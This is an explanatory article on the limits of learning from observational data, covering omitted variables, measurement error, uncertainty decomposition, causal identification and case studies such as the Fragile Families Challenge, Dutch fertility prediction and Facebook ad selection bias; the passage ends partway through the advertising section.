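# Omitted variables, measurement error and dependent data: what flexible machine-learning models cannot learn from observational data

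## What a flexible model learns from recorded data

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a developer gathers past cases, each with inputs X and an outcome Y, and an algorithm searches for a rule that predicts Y well from X. The inputs might be a patient's age and blood tests, and the outcome whether the patient returns to hospital within a month. Or the inputs might be the pixels of a photograph, and the outcome the name of the animal in it.

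Many of the examples come from observational data, such as hospital files and website click logs, which record events without a researcher assigning who received what. People often fit flexible learners to these data, such as neural networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it). Given enough data, a flexible learner can approximate almost any function of its inputs, but it learns only how the recorded outcome varies with the recorded inputs. That can differ from what the user wants to know when nobody recorded a relevant variable, when the inputs contain measurement error, or when the rows depend on one another.

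### From examples to a rule

The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019; published in *Machine Learning* in 2021) describes the standard form of the problem. The learner receives N pairs of inputs and outcomes. It chooses a prediction rule from a set of candidates called the hypothesis space, such as all straight lines or all functions that a certain neural network can compute. A loss function measures how wrong each guess is, for example by the squared difference between guess and outcome. The goal is to find the rule with the lowest average loss over the whole population from which the cases come. Nobody has data on the whole population, so the algorithm minimises the average loss on the training examples instead.

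That substitution usually rests on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each observation is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. Tosses of a single coin fit this description. Daily temperatures in one town are not independent, because warm days tend to follow warm days, and they are not identically distributed, because July differs from January.

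With unlimited i.i.d. data, a flexible learner trained with squared-error loss converges to the mean outcome given the inputs, E(Y | x). Among cases with the same inputs x, this mean is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from the outcomes, so a rule that returns it at every x has the lowest loss that any rule based on X can have. A nearest-neighbour method predicts at x by averaging the outcomes of the training cases closest to x. As data accumulate, it can average over more neighbours that are also closer to x, which brings its prediction towards E(Y | x). Neural networks reach the same result by a different method. If the loss scores a whole predicted distribution instead of a single number, the best possible prediction is the distribution of Y given x, P(Y | x).

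The Y in this statement is the recorded Y, including any errors. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023, revised January 2025), Gruber, Schenk and colleagues work out what this means for yes-or-no labels. The recorded share of yes labels at x equals the true share, plus the share of false yeses, minus the share of false noes. Suppose the true label is yes for 90 percent of cases at some x, and annotators flip one label in ten at random. False noes then make up 9 percent of all cases and false yeses 1 percent, so the recorded share is 82 percent, and a perfect learner with infinite data would return that figure. Such errors cancel out only where the true labels are evenly split between yes and no.

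### Three targets

Even with perfect labels, the question "how does Y depend on X?" can mean three different things, each with a different numerical answer in this invented example. Of 1,000 patients with an infection, 500 have mild cases and 500 have severe ones. All the patients with mild cases recover and none of those with severe cases do, whether or not they take a certain drug. 400 of the patients with mild cases take the drug, as do 100 of those with severe cases. The records show who took the drug (X) and who recovered (Y), but not how severe each case was (Z).

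Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 400 recovered, so P(recovery | drug) is 80 percent. Of the 500 who did not take it, 20 percent recovered. A flexible model will learn these rates, which are what an insurer needs to forecast recoveries from pharmacy records.

A doctor who can see how ill the patient is estimates a different quantity, P(Y | x, z), the distribution of the outcome given both the recorded variable x and the unrecorded severity z. Among patients who took the drug, the chance of recovery is 100 percent for mild cases and zero for severe ones. The 80 percent figure is an average over these two groups, which the records do not separate, and is not any individual patient's chance of recovery.

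A health ministry deciding whether to hand out the drug needs a third quantity, the outcome when someone changes X. Causal researchers write it P(Y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets X to the value x rather than just observing it. Of the 1,000 patients, 500 would recover whether all of them received the drug or none did. Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, a paper on modelling in biology, draw the same distinction between the blood pressure of patients who take a drug and the blood pressure of patients if someone gives it to them. They write that a model that only predicts can legitimately answer the question about patients who take it, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

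The intended relationship, in what follows, is whichever of these the user wants to know.

### Aleatoric, estimation and model uncertainty

Researchers divide the sources of prediction error into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the outcome that remains once the recorded inputs are known, which Gruber and colleagues measure by the variance Var(Y | x). Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and has two components. Estimation uncertainty comes from a finite sample and shrinks as independent data accumulate. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between the best model that can be learned and the intended relationship.

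For squared error the three line up with a textbook formula. Imagine training the same algorithm on many different samples and looking at its predictions at one x:

expected squared error = Var(Y | x) + variance of the prediction across samples + (bias of the prediction)²

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, which does not depend on the model. The variance of the prediction corresponds to estimation uncertainty, and the bias, the distance between the average prediction and E(Y | x), corresponds to model uncertainty. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays biased however large the sample is. A neural network can fit the curve, but its predictions have a higher variance on small samples.

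Authors use the term "model uncertainty" differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for the gap between the best rule in the hypothesis space and the best possible rule *given X*. This definition takes the choice of recorded inputs as fixed, so a user who wants P(Y | x, z) or P(Y | do(x)) needs a different reference point from the best rule given X.

### The case for neglecting model uncertainty

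If a flexible learner can approximate any function, the bias term should go to zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw this conclusion for nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks. The best rule such a method can express matches the best possible rule, or nearly so, and "model uncertainty essentially disappears". The remaining epistemic uncertainty is estimation uncertainty, which tends to be high for flexible methods when data are sparse and falls with more data.

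Two years earlier, Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". They worked on two tasks, labelling every pixel of a street scene and estimating the distance to each point in an image. They argued that modelling aleatoric uncertainty is most useful in fields with very large datasets, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. They still considered epistemic uncertainty useful for spotting inputs unlike anything in the training set. Gruber and colleagues cite both works for the view that flexibility makes model uncertainty negligible, but Kendall and Gal base their argument on the amount of data and barely discuss how well networks can approximate functions.

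The argument is sound when the goal is to predict Y from X. The insurer will only ever have pharmacy records, and 80 and 20 percent are the best forecasts those records allow. In some tasks, unrecorded variables also make no difference to Y once X is known. When annotators see only the photographs they label, everything about the scene that affects their labels is in the pixels, so knowing the animal's true species would not improve a prediction of the label from the pixels. A flexible network trained on enough labelled photographs therefore has no omitted-variable problem.

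Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that model uncertainty disappears only if one takes other assumptions about the setting for granted, such as a stable distribution. In the same survey, they show that adding a second feature can make two overlapping classes of points perfectly separable. Their claim therefore applies to a fixed set of inputs, and readers err when they extend it to a relationship that involves more than those inputs.

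### The reply: features that are missing or wrong

Gruber and colleagues object that the argument assumes that every relevant feature is available and free of error, which is not true in many applications. They support the objection with an identity that takes a few lines to derive.

Fix a value x of the recorded inputs. The best prediction from x alone is E(Y | x). With Z in hand it would be E(Y | x, Z). Split the error of the prediction from x alone into two pieces:

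Y − E(Y | x) = [Y − E(Y | x, Z)] + [E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x)]

Now square both sides and average over all cases with inputs x. The square of the left side averages to Var(Y | x). On the right, the squares of the two brackets remain, together with twice their product. The product averages to zero: for any given value of Z the right-hand bracket is a constant, and the left-hand bracket averages to zero because E(Y | x, Z) is the mean of Y for that value. So

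Var(Y | x) = average of Var(Y | x, Z) + average of [E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x)]²

where both averages run over the values that Z takes among cases with inputs x. The spread that the user sees without Z is thus the average spread that would remain with Z, plus the average squared gap between the prediction with Z and the prediction without it.

Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of x. Y averages 0 when Z is 0 and 10 when Z is 1, with a noise variance of 1 in both groups. Someone who knows Z predicts 0 or 10, and the variance around that prediction is 1. If Z is unknown, the best prediction is 5, which is always 5 away from the mean of the actual group. This adds 5² = 25 to the variance, for a total of 26.

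A larger sample barely reduces the error here. A learner that averages n rows at this x has an expected squared error of 26 + 26/n on a new case, which is 26.26 with 100 rows and 26.000026 with a million. The additional rows only make the estimate of 5 more precise. A more flexible learner does not help either, since 5 is already the best function of x. In the textbook formula, the 25 is part of Var(Y | x), the only term that neither the algorithm nor the sample can change.

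Recorded inputs related to Z recover some of the accuracy lost by omitting it. At an x where Z equals 1 for 90 percent of cases, the best prediction is 9. It misses the right mean by 1 when Z equals 1 and by 9 otherwise, so the average squared gap is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9 and the variance falls from 26 to 10. This is why many inputs can partly make up for a missing one. The learner uses x as a stand-in for Z, which improves prediction but biases any estimate of what changing x would do.

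An omitted variable Z can also change the noise in Y without changing its mean. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in one half of the cases and 9 in the other. The model without Z then reports a variance of 5 for every case. If the noise in each half is normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 reported standard deviations on either side of the mean covers practically all of the quiet cases and about 86 percent of the noisy ones. Gruber and colleagues point out that ordinary training would not select such a Z even if it were in the data, because it does not improve the accuracy of the prediction. Such differences in noise can arise, for example, when some annotators are less reliable than others.

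The same algebra applies to measurement error, the difference between the recorded value of an input and its true value. Let Z be the true value and X the recorded one, such as a sharp image and a blurred copy, and assume that the outcome Y depends only on Z. Each recorded x could have come from a range of true values. The variance of Y given x is the average variance of Y given Z over those true values, plus the variance of the expected outcome across them. Random error also flattens the learned relationship, an effect called attenuation. As the error grows, the recorded value carries less information, until the variable is effectively missing. Other inputs correlated with it take over its role in the prediction.

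### What counts as irreducible

Whether the 25 in the example is aleatoric or epistemic depends on which variables the analyst has. An analyst with only X finds a variance of 26 that no amount of data reduces, so by the usual definition all of it is aleatoric. An analyst who also has Z calls 1 of it aleatoric and attributes the other 25 to a model that lacks an input. Both apply the definition correctly. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a fair die, whose roll is pure chance when there are no inputs but would be close to certain given exact measurements of its starting position and rotation. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise treats aleatoric uncertainty as reducible by measuring additional features.

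Adding a feature makes the rule harder to fit, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it as lowering aleatoric uncertainty but raising epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the added difficulty is trivial because each group still has half of the rows. It may not be trivial with thousands of extra columns and a few thousand rows.

Since 2024, researchers have debated whether to keep the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at all. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue that two terms can't cover the at least four things researchers want to discuss: how uncertain a prediction is, how far that uncertainty would fall with more data, how accurate the model is, and how dispersed the data are. As a result, different papers use the same term for different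 quantities.

The measures that software reports have the same weakness. A common method is to train several networks separately, then treat their average individual uncertainty as the aleatoric part and their disagreement as the epistemic part. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) collects three studies in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, although people use the epistemic ones for that purpose.

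Measuring disagreement between networks does not reveal an omitted variable. Ten networks trained on the example without Z would all predict about 5, with a variance of about 26. A user who took this agreement as a sign of knowledge would wrongly conclude that nothing remained to be learned about the outcome.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with defining it as the part that more training data would remove. The proof uses a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin that is flipped once. All the training data have input 0, where each label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. At input 1, the label equals the hidden coin's result, so the training data give a user no information about it. The standard measure classes all of the user's uncertainty about that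 label as epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden coin's result would have none. But no number of further rows at input 0 would reduce this uncertainty, while a single row at input 1 would remove it. Young proposes dividing uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

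*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reaches a similar position by a different argument. It treats the question of whether uncertainty is reducible as incomplete unless it specifies which resource would reduce it. In one experiment, the true boundary between two classes was curved, and the researchers trained neural networks of different widths on 20,000 examples. Networks with one or two hidden units gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have removed this excess uncertainty, so it would have counted as noise under the usual test, but wider networks did remove it. This result is consistent with the flexible-learner argument, but the recorded inputs contained everything relevant, and extra width would not help in the example with Z.

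The split also has defenders. Sale and colleagues, in a 2026 paper discussed in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the distinction was always relative to a stated setup, and that critics have refuted particular formulas but not the idea itself. This seems right as far as it goes, and the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Nearly everyone now agrees that "irreducible" means nothing until someone has said what may change. With omitted variables, the practical danger is that the setup goes unstated and readers take "aleatoric" to mean "not removable" when it only means "not removable with these columns". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. An analyst who suspects a missing Z has this kind of doubt, and the dataset alone cannot settle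 it.

### Identification

The discussion so far concerns prediction. Estimating the effect of an action can be harder, because even unlimited data may not determine it. Statisticians call a quantity identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The drug's effect on the 1,000 patients is not identified from records of X and Y alone. A second scenario can show this by producing the same records with a different drug effect.

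In the explanation so far, the drug has no effect, and patients with mild cases are more likely to take it and more likely to recover. In the competing explanation, severity affects neither who takes the drug nor who recovers. Half of the patients take the drug for reasons unrelated to their health, and it raises the chance of recovery from 20 to 80 percent.

| | Drug does nothing, severity unrecorded | Drug works |
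|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients who took the drug | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among patients who did not | 20% | 20% |
| Recovery if everyone receives the drug | 50% | 80% |
| Recovery if no one receives it | 50% | 20% |

Records of X and Y can contain only the top two rows and the even split between takers and non-takers. With records from a billion patients, we could estimate these very precisely but would know no more about the bottom two rows. Van Aalst and colleagues cite the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost any system of causes and effects, observational data alone do not determine how the system responds to intervention, whatever class of model one fits. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of a class in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the highest grades. Nobody advises struggling students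 to work less, because aptitude plainly affects both study time and grades. That judgement comes from knowledge of students, and could not be drawn from more records of study time and grades.

An assumption, another column or another kind of data can supply the missing information. Severity in the drug example is a confounder, a variable that affects both who receives a treatment and the outcome. If severity is recorded and there is no other confounder, the drug's effect is identified. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is then the average of the rates at each level of severity among patients who took it, weighted by how common each level is in the whole population: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 percent. The predictive figure uses the same two rates but weights them by how common each level is among the takers: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 percent. Without data on severity, nobody can work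 out the weights needed for the first figure.

Recording as many variables as possible and letting the model keep those that improve its predictions can fail, as a simulation by Van Aalst and colleagues shows. In the simulation, a drug dose X lowers blood pressure Y, and the data contain three other variables. A influences the dose and affects pressure only through it. B also influences the dose, and shares an unrecorded cause with pressure. C influences neither dose nor pressure, but is an effect of two unrecorded causes, one that acts on dose and one that acts on pressure. Variables like C are known as colliders, and conditioning on them creates new associations. For example, a smoke alarm goes off for both fires and tests, which are unrelated, but once the alarm has sounded, learning that nobody is running a test makes a fire more likely.

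The researchers then fitted linear regressions with different sets of inputs. The regression on dose and B gave the true effect. The regression on dose alone made the drug appear to raise blood pressure, because B and a related hidden variable confounded the comparison. The regression on dose, A, B and C fitted the data best, but it also gave the dose effect the wrong sign. C is informative about the hidden cause of pressure, so including it improves prediction but distorts the estimate of the dose effect. When the researchers put the fitted terms into a model of the circulation and raised the dose, the version with C predicted a rise in pressure, whereas pressure fell in the true system.

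Because the researchers wrote the equations themselves, the example shows that the most predictive inputs can be the wrong ones to adjust for, but not how often this happens. It is also no reason to leave those inputs out when the goal is prediction. Someone who wants to predict a patient's blood pressure from the file should use C.

### When the data are not i.i.d.

Everything so far assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the draws are dependent, a dataset holds less information than the same number of independent observations would. For example, a network learns less about dogs from a hundred photographs of one dog than from a hundred photographs of different dogs. A dataset's effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Dependence also undermines cross-validation, the usual check on accuracy, in which an analyst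 repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If a random split puts photographs of the same dog in both parts, the network can score well by recognising that dog.

If the distribution changes, the learner converges to a relationship that no longer holds, or that never held where the model is used. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the simplest case, in which one can estimate a coin's bias from a long run of tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses. Gruber and colleagues describe a less obvious case from official statistics, where trained staff read people's descriptions of their jobs and assign each to an occupational category. Experts from different institutes chose the same code 57 percent of the time. Agreement was higher within an institute, about 71 percent at one and 84 percent at another, because each institute has its own unwritten coding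 habits. A model trained on one institute's codes learns those habits along with the occupations, and testing it on a random split of the same institute's data would not reveal them.

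## Predicting how children's lives turn out: thousands of variables and little accuracy

Between 1998 and 2000, researchers on what is now the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study recruited about 4,900 families who had just had a child in one of 20 large American cities. They deliberately included a high share of unmarried parents. They returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15 years old. They interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, gave vocabulary tests, measured height and weight, and noted the condition of the home. More than 1,700 publications have used the data. Few surveys have recorded so much of what social scientists think shapes a childhood, so the data are a good test of how well recorded variables can predict life outcomes.

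### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest built on these data, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Entrants only had to make forecasts, not say what would change a child's grades, so the bias that confounders cause in estimated effects was not a concern.

Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes of the rest. The six outcomes were the child's grade point average, the child's grit (perseverance, from four survey questions), the household's material hardship (from eleven questions about things like hunger and unpaid bills), eviction, a layoff of the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training. Valid entries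 came from 160 teams, using methods that ranged from linear regression to neural networks and boosted trees. The organisers scored the final entries on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The score was R², which compares a set of predictions with a very crude forecast, the average outcome among the training families:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of the training average)

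An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average outcome, and a negative value means they are worse.

The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Grades ran from 1 to 4, and predicting the average grade for every child would have given a typical error (the root mean square) of about 0.65 points. The winning entry, with an R² of 0.19, had a typical error of about 0.59.

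A low R² is harder to interpret when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports training-data rates of 6 percent for eviction, 21 percent for layoffs and 23 percent for job training, and argues that such differences make the R² values difficult to compare. If half of the families had a 1 percent risk of eviction and the other half 11 percent, a model that gave every family its exact risk would have an R² of only 0.04. That model might still help a housing charity decide whom to contact, but it would be poor at predicting whether any one family will be evicted.

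The organisers also fitted a simple benchmark, a regression with four predictors that an expert chose. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate.

The six outcomes in the Challenge might have been unrepresentative, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 age-15 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single, automatically chosen predictor was 0.01. On the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, their models were about as accurate as those of the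 winning teams.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. One or two variables accounted for nearly all of the accuracy in these cases. For income, the single-predictor regression matched the full procedure, and for height, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 were enough to reach 0.62.

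### Irreducible error and learning error

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to some of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They organised their findings by splitting the textbook formula for squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is Var(Y | x), here the spread of grades among children with identical records, averaged over all children. Learning error is the sum of the other two terms, variance and squared bias, so it includes error from having too few cases and from fitting a function of the wrong shape. An extra interview at age 12 could lower the irreducible error, but the researchers would count prediction with that interview as a different task.

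The researchers conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They mostly chose children whose grades were far above or far below what the best Challenge entry had predicted, and added some whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview knew neither the grades nor the prediction.

One of the children, whom the researchers call Charles, attended an online school. He usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him, and mostly did well. In the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead of studying. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. No survey that stopped at age 9 could have recorded these events, and a survey one term later would probably have recorded a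 different average.

Other children's stories involved things that a survey could have recorded by age 9. Lola's elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents gave her an address in the area of a better school. The survey had not measured this support, and her average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. For Hennessey, the problem was measurement error. In the survey at age 9, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. A model could not use her survey answer to distinguish her from other children who had given the same one. Her predicted average was 2.71, and her actual average was 1.25.

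These stories illustrate how children with the same record can end up with different grades, but we can't use them to work out how much of the total error each source accounts for. Hindsight is also a risk, because almost anyone who talks at length about their childhood will mention something that could explain a bad year at school. Withholding the grades from the interviewer reduces leading questions but doesn't remove this problem.

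The data seem to have lacked a very long list of circumstances, each important to a few children. The interviews did not turn up a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding a column for helpful neighbours might explain Lola's grades, but a model could use it only if the data contained enough children with such neighbours.

### Whether there were too few families

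When the results came out, Sara McLanahan, who had led the family study since the 1990s, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Both are sources of irreducible error. But learning error could also produce such low scores, and the Challenge alone cannot rule it out.

There were few cases for the number of variables. Only 1,165 of the 2,121 training families had a recorded grade average. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than there have ever been people. An expert could narrow the problem to 1,000 variables and allow only pairs of them to interact, but that would still leave 500,500 parameters to estimate.

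The agreement between teams does not settle the matter either. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and the teams tended to fail on the same children. This is good evidence that no team just picked a bad algorithm, but all the teams learned from the same families. If there were too few families to learn a complicated pattern from, every sensible method would miss it and make predictions close to the average, so the methods would agree.

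Salganik made a different argument in an interview with Maffeo and Rudin. Going from four variables to about 13,000 had improved the predictions only a little, so he doubted that "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a huge difference. But the small improvement could mean either that the other variables contain little information about the outcomes or that a few thousand families are not enough to extract it. Salganik himself was unsure whether more families would help, and said "who knows?" about what would happen with a million times as many.

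Cantrell and colleagues trained on at most about 1,700 families at a time and still predicted height and marital status fairly well, so a sample of this size is enough when one or two variables contain most of the information. But for 31 percent of the outcomes, their procedure selected a model that did worse than the single-predictor regression, which was also a candidate. They attribute this to sampling variability in model selection. If a sample is too small to reliably identify the better of two models, it is probably too small to detect subtle interactions among thousands of variables.

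A cleaner test is to keep the variables the same, add people and see where accuracy levels off.

### Millions of people in population registers

Some European governments keep linked records on all their residents, which makes such a test possible. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that Savcisens and colleagues trained on Danish registers covering about six million people. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In training, it first learns to fill in hidden events and recognise whether a sequence is in the right order, then learns to predict a particular outcome.

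In 2024, a contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) asked researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have a new child in the next three years. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), the paper that announced the contest, calls the survey data "wide" and the register data "long". The survey covered many subjects, including values, relationships and plans for children, but supplied only 987 training cases with known outcomes. The registers supplied about 4 million, with data on income, work, education, housing and family ties that often went back to the mid-1990s. The organisers kept each household together when they split the data, to reduce the risk that information about one member would reveal another's outcome.

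Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues published the results in September 2026 in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted). F1 equals 1 for perfect predictions and is not comparable with R².

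| Data and model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Registers: simple regression on age, family and education | 0.19 |
| Registers: best model, training set cut to the survey's size | 0.50 |
| Registers: fine-tuned life2vec | 0.57 |
| Registers: fine-tuned large language model | 0.57 |
| Registers: best model (boosted trees) | 0.59 |
| Survey: regression on stated plans for children only | 0.64 |
| Survey: best model (boosted trees) | 0.76 |

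Complex models improved predictions much more here than in the Challenge. The best register model scored three times as high as the simple demographic regression. Still, it identified only 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 45 percent of the births it predicted did not happen.

Training on more people improved accuracy, but the gains were marginal beyond roughly 100,000 cases. The best register model had an F1 of 0.50 with a training set the size of the survey's, and about 4,000 times as many cases raised it by 0.09. The levelling off could also mean that this type of model had stopped improving while a different type would have continued. The life2vec and language-model entries make that less likely, because they used the data very differently and scored slightly lower. Combining the best models did not improve accuracy either.

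This evidence suggests that both explanations of the Challenge results are partly right. A sample of one or two thousand lies on the rising part of the register curve, so the Challenge teams would probably have predicted grades somewhat better with 100,000 families. We don't know how much better, because births and grades are different outcomes and the family study is far too small to show how accurate predictions would be at that size. But if grades behave at all like births, the predictions would still have been far from accurate.

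The newer models in PreFer date from 2024, and others have appeared since. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on life histories from long-running surveys, with each event written out as text. A model that has already learned how lives tend to go from a vast amount of text may need fewer cases, which would reduce learning error. It would still lack the information that Charles was going to spend a term in the basement. Cantrell and colleagues expect that another recent type of model, pretrained on many different tables of data, might improve on their results, but nobody has yet tried it on their 484 outcomes.

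### One missing column

The survey model did better than the register model despite having a tiny fraction of the training cases. The raw scores exaggerate its lead, because 22 percent of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15 percent in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues matched the rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a 95 percent interval from 0.56 to 0.69 that includes the register model's 0.59. When they tested both models on the same 395 held-out survey members, the survey model had the lower mean squared error. These results suggest that the survey model was at least as good, and probably a little better.

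Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A regression on that one variable scored 0.64, higher than most of the survey entries. When the researchers retrained two of the survey models without it, accuracy dropped substantially, and the other survey variables did not make up for the loss. The registers do not contain this variable. Models trained on them can partly infer it from age, marriage and the ages of existing children, as recorded variables often stand in for an omitted one, but even with 4 million cases the inference was not good enough for them to outperform the survey models.

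The two sources also contain different information. Sivak and colleagues added the register model's estimate of each person's probability of a birth as an input to the survey model. Where this estimate was available, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. They attribute the improvement partly to the additional variables in the registers and partly to the patterns that a model can learn from a larger sample.

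### The part due to chance

Even a complete record of everyone's circumstances and plans would not predict births perfectly, because conception and pregnancy involve chance. Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much chance limits prediction. They took the ages, partnerships and intentions of real survey members and assumed that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years would start trying at once. The simulation then drew the month of conception, miscarriages and contraceptive failures at random, using rates from medical research. They fitted a model with all three variables that affected births in the simulation, so its remaining errors were due to chance alone.

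That model scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey population and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register population. The lower score in each range applies if contraceptive failure accounts for 17 percent of births, and the higher score if it accounts for 1 percent. The best real models scored 0.76 and 0.59, well below these ceilings, so the biology of reproduction explains only part of their error.

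The true ceiling could be lower, because people change their minds, separate and lose jobs, and the simulation includes none of this. It could also be higher, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as chance, while some of those differences have genetic or environmental causes that researchers could in principle measure.

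## Facebook advertising: 5,000 user features that did not remove selection bias

Entrants in the Fragile Families Challenge and PreFer only had to forecast outcomes, but a company that advertises on Facebook wants to know how many people bought something because they saw its ad. The records show who saw the ad and who bought, but people who see an ad differ in many ways from people who do not.

### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

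An automated auction fills each advertising slot on Facebook. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer explain in *Close Enough?* (2022) that the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad, and the estimated probability that this particular user will do what the advertiser wants. An advertiser who wants sales therefore tends to reach people who were already likely to buy. Users also have to open Facebook during the campaign to see the ad, and people who open it often are generally more active online, including in web shops. Both mechanisms create selection bias, meaning that buyers would be more common among people who saw the ad than among those who didn't, even if the ad had no effect.

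The usual remedy is to compare users who saw the ad with users who have the same recorded features but did not see it. This comparison gives the ad's effect under unconfoundedness, the assumption that, among users with the same recorded features, seeing the ad is unrelated to what they would do with or without it. Records of an ordinary campaign cannot confirm this assumption because they don't show what users who saw the ad would have done without it.

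The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that users with any given features have some chance of seeing the ad and some chance of missing it. Gordon and colleagues argue that everyday chance events create this overlap. One of two similar users may be hiking with no signal, the advertiser may have used up its budget for the day, or a user may stop scrolling just above the ad.

### Omitted-variable bias

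Let D be 1 for users who saw the ad and 0 for the rest, and let Z be an unrecorded variable. Suppose that

Y = a + θD + γZ + noise

where θ is the effect of the ad, γ is the effect of Z, and the noise is unrelated to both D and Z. An analyst who lacks Z can only regress Y on D. We can always split Z into c + δD, the part that a straight line in D predicts, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with D. Substituting this into the equation gives

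Y = (a + γc) + (θ + γδ)D + remainder and noise

so with unlimited data the regression converges to θ + γδ. In words:

estimated slope = true effect + (effect of Z on Y) × (slope of Z on the treatment)

When the treatment is binary, the slope of Z on the treatment is the difference in average Z between treated and untreated people.

In an invented example, an ad raises everyone's chance of buying by 1 percentage point. Without the ad, 10 percent of heavy shoppers and 2 percent of other users would buy. The platform has not recorded who the heavy shoppers are.

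| | Saw the ad | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are heavy shoppers | 70% | 30% |
| Would buy without the ad | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Actually buy | 8.6% | 4.4% |

The raw gap is 4.2 points, which matches the formula (1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2). With 10,000 users in each group, a 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 3.5 to 4.9 points. With a million in each group, it runs from about 4.1 to 4.3. Neither interval contains the true effect of 1 point.

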